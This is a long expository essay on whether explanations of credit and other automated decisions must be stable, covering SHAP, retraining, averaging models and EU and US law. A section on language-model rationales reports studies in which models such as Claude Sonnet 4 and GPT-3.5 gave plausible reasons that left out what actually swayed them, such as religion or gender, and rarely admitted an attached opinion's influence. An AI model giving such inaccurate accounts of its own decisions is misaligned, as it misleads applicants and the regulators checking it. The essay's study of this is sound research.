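Suppose a lender trains a model that gives salary an importance of 30 and bonus 10, then retrains and gets a model that gives salary 10 and bonus 30. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. Putting salary first is unfaithful to the second model, and putting bonus first is unfaithful to the first. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when retraining can reverse the order of two features. The researchers have verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

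Correlation explains why retraining can reverse the ranking of two features, although the argument itself does not use it. If salary and bonus are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher. Any fixed ranking is then wrong for half of all retrained models, and two models disagree half of the time.

Higher correlation makes each individual model more lopsided. In XGBoost and similar programs, once a tree has used salary, only a share $1 - \rho^2$ of the variation in bonus is left for later trees to use, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 19%. In an idealized model, the favoured input therefore receives

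$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as much importance as the other one. The researchers compared this formula with real XGBoost models by counting how many times as often the trees split on the favoured input:

| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
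| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

At high correlations, the ratio in real trees is far below what the formula predicts. One reason is that a single yes-or-no split captures at most $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variation in a normally distributed input, which leaves more for the input correlated with it. But even a ratio of 1.3 ranks one input above the other, and the next training run can reverse that order.

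For inputs that matter exactly equally, the order is a coin flip however strong the correlation is. For inputs that differ slightly, a higher correlation makes the order less certain. In a linear model trained on $n$ applicants, the variance of the difference between the two estimated weights is at least

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcome. Compared with uncorrelated inputs, this minimum is ten times as large at a correlation of 0.9 and a hundred times as large at 0.99.

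It is less clear how much the effects of two inputs must differ before XGBoost ranks them reliably. In two of the paper's simulations, both with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

### Averaging over many models

The researchers' remedy, called DASH, is to train many models that differ only by chance, typically 25, and average their SHAP values. Interchangeable inputs end up with about the same average, so the lender reports them as tied. Inputs that really differ become easier to tell apart. If the true gap between two inputs is $\Delta$, and the gap varies between models with standard deviation $s$, the average over $M$ models puts them in the wrong order with a probability of about

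$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap half as large as the standard deviation, one model gets the order wrong 31% of the time, and 11 models bring this below 5%. Closer pairs are expensive. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, the formula calls for about 120 models.

In the experiment on that pair, the flip rate fell from 45% with one model to 30% when averaging 25 models and zero when averaging 50. The zero is probably too low, because the researchers had only 50 models and so had no second average of 50 to compare with the first.

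This stability takes computing time and makes the lender's explanation less complete, because it does not rank tied inputs against each other. The loss is often small, since retraining might have reversed their order anyway.

The loss of faithfulness matters more, because the averaged explanation describes 25 models and only one of them scored the applicant. Suppose that model took off 15 points for her bonus and 2 for her salary, while most of the others did the reverse. The average would then misstate why she was refused. Caraker and colleagues suggest that an adverse action notice could name income and the debt-to-income ratio as joint primary factors. That would be accurate only if both mattered in the model the lender used.

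A lender could avoid this problem by also averaging the scores of the 25 models and basing its decisions on the average score. SHAP values are linear in the score, so with a common baseline the average of the 25 explanations is exactly the explanation of the average score. But the lender would then have to run and validate 25 models instead of one.

Of the duties covered so far, the FCRA's list of key factors is the closest to what the theorem describes, because the list must be in order of importance and so cannot easily contain ties. But the list explains one score from one model. The FCRA does not require next year's model to produce the same order, so a lender can give up retraining stability and keep a faithful and complete list. The theorem also does not concern input stability. Maria and Jonas can get the same ranking or different ones from a single model that is never retrained.

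Caraker and colleagues also argue that if zip code is a proxy for race and is correlated with income, a discrimination audit that uses SHAP to check whether the model relies on zip codes is a coin flip. This is true when the audit is used to predict how the next version of the model will behave. It is not true in the same sense of an audit of the version in use, because that version relies on zip codes to some definite extent. Regulators should therefore be careful about approving a retrained model on the basis of an old audit.

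### What an explanation reveals about other cases

If the bank tells Maria that she would have got the loan with €10,000 in savings, she will assume that €10,100 would also have been enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies when an explanation justifies any such conclusion about cases other than the recipient's own.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the bank might be using, as far as Maria knows. Her score rules out every model in $\mathcal{F}$ that would have given her a different one. Call the remaining models $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation rules out some of these as well, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Now draw a random sample $S$ of other people and consider all the combinations of scores that each set of models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough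 samples,

$$\Pr\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0,$$

which means that there is some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation excludes a combination that was possible before. This is a low bar. An explanation clears it even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around Maria.

Many explanations still fail if Maria knows too little about the model:

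| Method | No information if she knows only that the model is | Informative if she also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, the model's slope at her data | Differentiable | The slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has no more than a certain depth |
| Anchors | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited, or the anchor's rule has no exceptions |
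| Counterfactual | Continuous, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or no closer counterfactual exists |

The proofs construct a model that fits the explanation and gives other people any chosen scores. Maria's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of people, real or invented, who share at least one exact value with her, such as savings of exactly €3,000. If savings and income can take any value, a random sample will almost certainly contain nobody who shares a value with her. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample into a separate tiny box, assign any score to it, and adjust scores elsewhere to keep the average the same, so Maria's SHAP values do not change. The same construction works if she collects letters from any finite number of other applicants.

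Real credit data often contain categories and counts, and many applicants share the same values on these, so this construction does not carry over directly. The paper also proves that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a known, evenly spaced grid. A scorecard is this kind of model if its bands are equally wide. In the Austrian phone contract case, the court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the exact intervals, and an applicant could use information like that to work out which grid to assume.

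Stability helps here. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient explanation becomes informative if the recipient knows that the gradient is stable around her data. A counterfactual becomes informative if the bank also reports its score and a limit on how fast scores can change. Suppose the bank tells Maria that she would have scored 52.01 with €11,000 in savings, and that a €1,000 change in savings never changes a score by more than 2 points. The pass mark is 50, so she can work out that any amount from €9,995 to €12,005 would have been enough if everything else had stayed the same. Günther and colleagues later proposed explanation cards to supply such guarantees.

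But a stable explanation may not be informative. If Maria already knew the weights of the bank's linear model, she would learn nothing from a letter that repeated them, even though the explanation would be the same for every applicant.

The law aims to let people understand a decision well enough to contest it. Conclusions about other cases can help with that, for example if Maria wants to show that the bank treats comparable people differently. But an explanation that is uninformative about other cases can still be true. Maria's low savings did take 12 points off her score compared with the average applicant, and the CJEU requires the bank to explain the procedure it applied to her data, not to other people's data.

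"No information" is also a very strict standard, because it means Maria cannot rule out anything with certainty. The paper leaves for future research the conclusions that are only very probable. Maria can reasonably assume that her bank does not approve people with €10,000 in savings and refuse those with €10,100, but she cannot be sure from the letter alone.

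## Reasons written by language models

Maria's bank has so far drawn its reasons from SHAP values. It could also use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, in either of two ways. The language model could read her application, recommend refusing it and write down its reasons. Or another model could score her, SHAP could identify what lowered her score, and the language model would only turn that list into a readable letter. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions are experimenting with such rewording for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers.

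An explanation that a language model has only reworded is fairly easy to check, because anyone with the SHAP values can compare them with the letter. But if the language model itself recommended the refusal, its rationale is the only list of reasons the bank has, and the bank must run experiments to find out whether that rationale is true.

### When the language model makes the decision

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each to fit the text so far. If it writes "refuse" and then a rationale, that rationale only has to be a plausible continuation. The model could write a convincing paragraph about Maria's savings whether or not they affected the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same process generates the answer and the explanation, and that the model has no access to information about that process. Asking for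 the reasons first lets them influence the answer, but other details in the application can still influence both. Changing the order can also change the decision that the bank wanted to explain.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish unsound explanations, which cite something that did not influence the answer, from incomplete ones, which omit something that did. They reproduce an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and one explanation cited her problem-solving skills. After the researchers swapped the two genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. One explanation cited her experience, and none of the explanations gave gender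 as a reason.

Newer models' explanations also omit influences on their answers. Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B factual questions with somebody's opinion about the answer attached. When the opinion changed the answer, the explanation acknowledged this in about 23% of cases for Qwen and 12% for Gemma. An instruction to ignore such opinions reduced these rates to 2% and zero.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that influenced language models' decisions but were left out of their stated reasons. They tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Software wrote two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's name. Some decisions will differ by chance, but chance should favour both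 versions equally, so the researchers looked for an imbalance. They counted a factor as hidden if the imbalance was statistically significant and the model cited the factor in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Either explanation would look acceptable in a decision letter. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

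Hidden influences affected the decisions of all seven models. In loan decisions, they included a formal writing style and good English, which few lenders would think to test. The effects were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, so they would leave most decisions unchanged. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no effect of names when four models assessed 210 résumés, though a sample of that size might miss an effect of three percentage points.

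Stated reasons do contain some real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation of one case helps to predict what the model will do in a similar one. Other models made the predictions, with and without the explanation, for cases that differed in at most two respects. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the measure is

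$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An increase from 80% to 84% would score 20%. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations also helped more than ones written by other models that had given the same answer, so they contained something beyond generally plausible reasons.

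However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. Even if explanations are informative on average, that does not help an applicant whose letter gives a false one.

### The same answer with different reasons

Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. If the model happens to write "income" instead of "savings" early in Maria's rationale, the rest of the rationale will follow from that word. Rerunning her case can therefore change the reasons even if the answer stays the same.

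A language model can also change only the wording of a reason. "Your savings are too low" and "You have not saved enough" give the same reason, while "Your income is too low" gives a different one. But the third sentence shares more words with the first than the second does, so a study that compares texts word by word would wrongly treat it as the closer match.

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tried to isolate the reasons that language models give. Four language-model judges repeatedly checked whether generated HR texts, such as performance reviews, followed their instructions. Software extracted the core of each justification, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped those with nearly the same meaning. The stability score is the share of runs in the largest group.

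| What the judge checked | Same verdict | Same reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, such as word limits | Over 99% | As low as 19% |
| Whether particular items appeared in the text | Over 99% | Over 90% |
| Tone and style | Over 99% | 35% to 83% |

The word-limit result is clear because a text cannot be both 155 and 162 words long. The tone results are harder to interpret because Shergadwala set the grouping strictly enough to separate 155 from 156, and this probably counts some paraphrases as new reasons.

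*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) had a model apply written rules to 100 cases, 1,000 times each, at a low temperature. The model made the same decision on each case every time, approving 84 and removing 16, but its reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half of the cases. Raising the temperature tenfold increased the average instability only from 0.18 to 0.22 on the paper's scale. The paper therefore attributes most of the instability to ambiguous rules, which support several justifications for the same answer. If that is right, lowering the temperature will do little to make the reasons in a bank's letters consistent.

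Researchers can also keep the case the same and reword the question. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), which concerns matching records that describe the same thing, compares how models rank the inputs under different prompts. For counterfactual explanations, the paper measures how similar the texts are, which is a weaker test because, unlike a comparison of rankings, it depends on how the explanations are worded.

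The order and style of the material can change the decision too. When Roy and colleagues asked models to choose between two résumés, the choice depended significantly on which came first. Praise for the winner's experience is an incomplete rationale if reversing the order would have changed the winner. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept the qualifications fixed and varied the wording, structure and polish of résumés. Decisions were unstable in all six model setups they tested.

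### Rewording reasons from another model

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two credit models with 24 inputs on loans from LendingClub. They gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct ranking of the inputs for individual borrowers and asked them to return it as a list. Only one of the 3,000 outputs contained an error, which changed delinquencies in the past two years to the past two months.

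The researchers then withheld the ranking and asked the language models for the four most important inputs. The models identified between 6% and 23% of them, while picking four of the 24 inputs at random would identify 17% on average. With two worked examples in the prompt, the models identified between 18% and 52%. A language model given only the application and the score is therefore mostly guessing which inputs mattered most, and its guesses will sound like common sense about credit.

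Writing a letter is also harder for a language model than copying a list. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models write letters about 400 unfavourable decisions in credit, employment and education. Each prompt contained the person's data and the three largest SHAP values. Another language model then extracted the facts from each letter so that software could compare them with the prompt. In a manual check, 94 of 100 extractions were entirely correct.

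| Model | Correct data values | Correct direction of influence | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most errors of direction presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the German Credit data, having no checking account counterintuitively improved applicants' scores, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a disadvantage. The models also invented facts. For example, they wrote that the records of some students who had never failed a class showed "challenges in the past".

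The prompt contributed to these errors. It supplied the three largest SHAP values, whether those inputs had helped or hurt the student. For a third of the students all three had helped, so the language model had to explain a bad outcome using only factors in the student's favor. A lender would probably get fewer such errors if it supplied only the inputs that lowered the score. FinRegLab's comparison of explanation tools found a similar advantage in selecting only harmful inputs.

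A denial letter can also give a true reason without helping the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied denials under fixed written rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family had assets over $100,000 and owned a suitable home, each of which disqualified it from public housing. Gemma-4-12B listed only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would refuse again because of the home.

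Arunkumar had 20 models explain such denials and checked whether any change to the facts they cited could reverse the decision. Where several rules applied, such a change could reverse the decision for 92% to 99% of the explanations from the strongest models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but for only 23% to 70% of those from the smallest. With four or more independent grounds for denial, the strongest models averaged 84%. Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models considerably. Hiding the rules lowered the rate, which fell from 100% to 15% for Gemma-4-31B on public housing cases.

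Checking only whether the reasons are correct would miss this problem. Language-model judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high mark for correctness, and the marks differed little between useful and useless explanations.

### Whether the explanation depends on the applicant's group

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* tested whether models explain the same decision differently to different people. It used 80 scenarios in hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgment. Each prompt stated the decision and asked only for an explanation. A second version of each prompt changed the person's name or another sign of gender, race, age or religion. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 400 pairs of explanations.

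The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, with a median difference of 13.5. The average difference was 13 words for Llama 3.3 70B and 74 for Qwen3 32B, which sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other.

The paper calls these differences highly significant, but its test ignores their direction, so almost any variation would pass. It also has no baseline. Two names from the same group might have produced equally large differences, and the study did not try this. Its comparison of which group got more is more informative:

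| Comparison | Length in words | Distinct points | Tone, from −1 to 1 | Share of specialist terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +17.3* | +1.25* | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Racial minorities compared with White people | −2.2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Older compared with younger people | −2.6 | −0.31 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.04 | 0.00 |

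The asterisks mark differences that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The paper made 25 such comparisons, including those for reading level and combined groups. Four reached that threshold, and about one would do so by chance. There is some evidence that women got longer explanations, but the result for Muslims rests on only eight scenarios. Neither tone nor specialist vocabulary, which is the closest measure of specificity, differed consistently.

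The study measured the style of explanations more than their content. It counted the points in each explanation but did not record what they were, so two people could have received the same number of entirely different reasons. It also could not check whether the reasons were true, because the prompts supplied a made-up decision.

Van den Bulck and colleagues could check the reasons given in the letters because they knew the SHAP values. GPT-4o mini mentioned students' health in 2% of letters when the prompt described it as good, and in 44% when the researchers changed the label to bad. In nearly half of its mentions of poor health, it falsely wrote that health had affected the outcome. The scoring model had not used health, and the prompt included this information.

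In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no role. The letters were limited to 250 words, so this assurance left less room for the explanation. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the less important factors when the prompt included their race, and 28% when it did not.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had four small models decide real US mortgage applications and give reason codes for denials. When the researchers changed only the neighbourhood, from mainly White to mainly minority, the models added reasons, most of which the actual lender had not given. The paper measures agreement between model and lender as the number of codes both gave divided by the number either gave. The change of neighbourhood lowered agreement slightly for three of the models, by 0.008 to 0.023 on average.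 Overall agreement was only 0.21 to 0.40, but that does not make the models' reasons unfaithful, because they were reasons for the models' own decisions, not the lenders'.

### Could a generated rationale satisfy the law?

A language model can easily write specific reasons for a US adverse action notice. "Your monthly debts take up 45% of your income" is more specific than most reason codes. Regulation B also requires the reasons to be accurate, however fluently they are written. If not having a checking account raised an applicant's score but the letter counts this against her, the lender has given her a wrong reason, even though its SHAP calculation was right.

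A lender whose language model made the decision could argue that the model had read the debt ratio and therefore considered it. But in the example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the model approved an application with the same ratio when the sentence about religion was different. If that sentence decided the case, the notice leaves out a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues argue that notices exist partly to discourage discrimination, and that they could not do so if creditors could name a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. Refusing the application because of religion would also be unlawful. Proving that the sentence decided the case would take repeated runs of both versions, since a single change in the outcome may be chance.

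Nobody tests whether loan officers know their own reasons, and psychologists might well find that they often don't. A lender might cite this as grounds for not testing a model, but Regulation B makes no exception for sincere mistakes in identifying the principal reasons, and a model is much easier to test than a person because the lender can change one fact and run it again.

EU law leads to a similar result. The CJEU requires the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and a plausible text about savings does not show that the model applied any principle about savings. Nor is an invented reason one of the "main elements of the decision" under Article 86 of the AI Act. Without referring to the law, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) likewise accepts a model's plausible text as a rationale but not as evidence of what produced a decision.

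The bank could also comply by telling people how a variation in their data would have changed the result, as the court suggested in its judgment. The bank should not ask the language model for this. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models are unreliable at stating which changes would alter their own answers. But the bank can change the data itself and run the model again. If the model approves Maria in 2 of 100 runs with €3,000 in savings and in 97 of 100 with €10,000, the bank has shown that her savings affect the result, whatever the model's rationale contains. A court might still want to know why the bank accepts that a few runs give the opposite result by chance.

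Luo and colleagues suggest changing the decision to fit the explanation. Their software deletes every fact in the application that was left out of the first explanation, runs the model again and uses the new answer. The explanation becomes more faithful because the deleted facts cannot affect the new decision. But the bank has to accept that some decisions will change, and the explanation can still include facts that had no effect.

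US regulators' general statements on AI and complex models already apply to this problem. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying what AI agents claim, builds on one of them, the CFPB's withdrawn 2023 circular. Each reason in a notice would come with a check that an examiner can rerun against the underlying data. The check would catch a wrong figure for someone's savings, but not a correct figure that had no effect on the decision.

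Having a person check whether the model's rationales are plausible would not satisfy the CFPB's examiners, who wanted auto lenders to validate their reasons, or Colorado's August draft on hiring. The check would miss any factor that influenced a decision but that the model did not mention.

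## Whether a duty to give accurate reasons implies a duty to give stable ones

Regulation B and the GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it, both require accurate reasons, and neither mentions input stability. A duty to give accurate reasons may still imply a duty to give stable ones, since one duty can imply another. For example, a lender that must give the principal reasons for a refusal must also find out what they were, although Regulation B does not explicitly tell it to investigate. The few scholars who have compared explanation duties with lists of technical properties disagree about whether accuracy implies stability.

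*Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) sorts the explanation duties of private companies into four levels. A company may have to disclose the main factors, all the factors, how it combined them in a decision, or the whole model. None of these levels concerns how one person's explanation relates to another's. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) does consider this. It distinguishes "consistency", which covers whether rerunning an explanation method on the same input gives the same explanation, from "continuity", which is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. It concludes that a right to explanation requires consistency but not continuity.

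Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025) take the opposite view in *How should an explanation be?*, arguing that EU law requires explanations to be truthful and that truthfulness "demands technical accuracy, fidelity, robustness, and homogeneity". By robustness they mean that similar cases get similar explanations, a property that Sovrano and colleagues also mark as required under the AI Act. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call these properties indispensable for a correct explanation but do not explain how stability follows from truthfulness. At least four arguments could connect the two.

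### Two runs, two reasons

One argument starts from accuracy:

1. The bank must tell Maria the principal reasons for its decision.
2. If rerunning her unchanged case produces different principal reasons, they cannot all be right.
3. The bank must therefore use a method that gives stable reasons.

A duty to give accurate reasons implies a duty to give stable ones only if "stable" means that rerunning the explanation for the same case gives the same reasons. Jonas has different savings from Maria, so his letter explains a different case, and the premises allow both letters to be right even if their reasons differ.

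The second premise also needs a qualification, because one event can have several true explanations. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* gives the example of a driver who stalls a car and says the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch pedal. His explanation is genuine, even though it leaves out nearly all the mechanics and a mechanic could give a very different one. Similarly, the bank can truthfully tell Maria that low savings took 12 points off her score, or that she would have got the loan with a higher income, because these statements answer different questions. But reruns with the same method and baseline answer the same question, so conflicting results cannot all be right unless the reasons are tied.

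Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, go further and deny that a complicated model has a unique true reason for its decision. Every explanation method makes assumptions about what to measure. Methods that ignore the model altogether can be ruled out, but they argue that nobody can show one reasonable method to be more correct than another. If so, the first premise is doubtful, because "the principal reasons" do not exist until somebody has chosen a method.

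The commentary on Regulation B allows for this by naming two methods and accepting either. Once a lender picks one, there is a right answer for each applicant, and software that relies on random samples can miss it. The argument is therefore still a good one for rerun reproducibility.

Fresz and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a more modest argument. They worry that conflicting explanations of one case would confuse people without technical training, who could not tell which to believe or which software settings had caused the conflict. That would be a reason to avoid conflicting explanations even if all of them were true. This reason does not extend to Jonas's explanation, which Maria normally never sees.

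They also concede that current methods cannot guarantee a correct explanation, and suggest checking whether several methods agree. The bank would then also have to test for agreement between methods, but still not for input stability. As they point out, agreement does not prove that an explanation is correct, and there is no established way to resolve a disagreement.

### Advice that fails after a small change

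Another argument starts from what explanations are for:

1. An explanation should enable people to contest a decision or do better next time.
2. Advice that fails after a trivial change in someone's circumstances does neither.
3. Explanations must therefore be stable under trivial changes.

The first premise has good support. Bibal and colleagues identify two purposes of explanation duties in general, one of which is to let people act on the decision. A refused borrower might go to a bank with more favourable criteria, or sue if the criteria were unlawful. But laws differ in how far they protect each use. The CJEU relied on the right to contest, while Regulation B does not require reasons to work as advice.

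The second premise is also plausible, because advice to make the smallest possible change leaves almost no margin. If Maria saves another €7,000 as advised but her income falls by €100 in the meantime, she scores 49.91 in the linear example, and the bank refuses her again.

Maria needed a range. The bank could have told her that €10,000 would be enough as long as she earned at least €38,000, and that she would need another €500 in savings for every €1,000 her income fell below that. It could have told Jonas to raise his income to €52,000 and keep at least €3,000 in savings. The advice would differ, but both applicants could use it. If the bank told every refused applicant that "your finances were too weak", the letters would match but help nobody. The argument from usefulness therefore supports stating the limits within which advice holds, as in the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues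 propose, rather than giving neighbours identical reasons.

It also supports retraining stability at least as strongly as input stability. Bordt and colleagues used a model made of decision trees to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit data. Fewer than half of them also worked for a logistic regression, although both models had made the same decision about that person. If the bank replaces its model while Maria is saving, its advice may fail even if her other circumstances stay the same. A promise from the bank to honour its advice for a year would protect her better than any property of the explanation software.

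A range does not ensure that the bank picks good advice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the same data when they used a common type of complex model. A bank could choose one that is easy to state but nearly impossible to follow. Fresz and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals are enough for contesting a decision, because counterfactuals reveal little about how the decision was made. They think organizations should also provide feature attributions.

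It is less clear that instability makes decisions harder to contest. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier experiments with conflicting results. Explanations alone did not lead participants in one experiment to question how the decisions were made, but counterfactuals did in the other, because they revealed structural inconsistencies in the system. If a difference of ten euros changes the main reason for a refusal, that inconsistency may be the applicant's best argument against it, and software that smoothed the explanations would hide it.

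### Similar people and similar reasons

The argument from equal treatment is the only one of the four that is directly about Maria and Jonas:

1. Decision-makers must treat like cases alike.
2. The reasons that people receive are part of how they are treated.
3. Maria and Jonas are alike in every way that matters.
4. They must therefore receive similar reasons.

The first premise is too broad for a private bank, which must not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex but has no general duty to treat similar customers alike. It fits public authorities better. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues derive a general requirement of equal treatment from the rule of law, one of the EU's founding values, and note that public bodies must also give reasons for their decisions.

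In interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation, Schmude and colleagues used the case of the French family benefits agency, which predicts welfare fraud with a logistic regression. The system covers about 13 million households and flags 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. Suppose an agency used such a score to suspend the benefits of two nearly identical families, and told one that the main reason was a recent move and the other that it was irregular income. The families could reasonably ask whether the agency had applied the same rule to both.

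Equal treatment requires the agency to use the same weights for both families, but not to give them identical reasons. Under a French rule described by Bibal and colleagues, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must, on request, disclose the factors and, where appropriate, their weights in that person's case. With this information, the families could see that the agency had used the same weights for both, even though a different factor came first for each.

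The third premise fails wherever the rule contains a threshold, such as a minimum age. On the bank's scorecard, €3,005 in savings is a similar threshold. Maria and Jonas are on different sides of it, so the difference between them matters under the rule, however small it is in euros. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues allow for this in their definition of robustness. They expect similar explanations for similar cases unless there are good reasons for a difference, such as dissimilar model predictions.

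The argument is stronger for near-ties like the one in the linear example, where no threshold separates the two applicants. But in those cases the bank can give both applicants both reasons.

Lawmakers who want explanations to compare people can write that into the duty. Bibal and colleagues cite EU procurement law, under which a losing bidder for a public contract can ask about the characteristics and relative advantages of the winning bid. The Consumer Credit Directive gives refused borrowers no similar right. Even the procurement rule does not require the authority to give similar losing bidders similar reasons.

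Equal treatment better supports homogeneity, another property on Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues' list. Explanations are homogeneous if they are equally faithful for different groups. Suppose the bank's letters gave the true main reason to 95% of refused men but only 80% of refused women. A larger share of the women would prepare to contest a reason that had not mattered. A test of input stability could miss this disparity, because the letters to similar women might all be wrong in the same way.

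### Reasons that nobody can check

The last argument concerns proof:

1. A right to accurate reasons is worth little if nobody can check them.
2. Nobody can check reasons that cannot be reproduced.
3. The bank must therefore give stable reasons.

Bibal and colleagues find that the other purpose of explanation duties is to allow decisions to be checked. Courts and authorities can't judge whether a decision was lawful without knowing the criteria behind it, and companies have less incentive to use unlawful criteria if they would struggle to hide them.

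Bordt and colleagues explain why nobody should simply trust the bank's explanation. Engineers working to improve a model all want good explanations. When a bank refuses a loan, however, the applicant may want to use the explanation against the bank, and the bank would like to give one that she cannot contest. Without lying, the bank can choose the explanation method, the settings, the model and the reference data. In a simple example in the paper, changing only the reference data moved nearly all the weight from one input to another. The explanations may also reveal little about the model. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier that was right 96% of the time were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels.

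Even with input stability, the bank could pick the most convenient baseline, apply it to every customer, and give similar customers very similar reasons. A rule against switching methods between applicants would at least stop the bank from picking a convenient method for each letter, but that is a rule about procedure.

To reproduce Maria's reasons, an examiner has to rerun her case but doesn't need Jonas's. The bank can make this possible by keeping her data, the model, the baseline and the starting value for the random draws. It would have to show these records to a court or data protection authority, which can examine them even if they contain trade secrets. Fresz and colleagues want company directors and manufacturers to keep their explanations, but think an organization can generate an applicant's explanation when she asks for it. That works only if the organization still has the model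 that assessed her.

Fresz and colleagues' discussion of directors contains the best legal basis for a reproducibility check. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that directors who rely on an outside expert must check whether the advice is plausible. They say this includes looking for contradictions that a layperson could notice, and they apply the same standard to AI. If a director's software recommended buying a company, citing its patents on Monday and its low debts on Tuesday, the director should find out why the reasons for the same recommendation had changed before relying on it.

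Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner should spend time on explanations, because anyone who can run the model on chosen inputs can test it directly, for instance by measuring whether it approves men and women at different rates. This is sensible advice for finding discrimination, but a regulator enforcing a duty to give accurate reasons must also establish whether Maria's letter was true, which requires comparing the letter with the model.

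Applicants could hardly do this themselves. Fresz and colleagues even suggest limiting how many explanations each person can request, because many explanations together might reveal whose data the organization used to train its model.

### When a true explanation has to change

The strongest objection to a general stability duty is that it would sometimes force organizations to give false reasons. On the scorecard, the score jumps by 8 points at €3,005, so a faithful explanation has to jump by the same amount.

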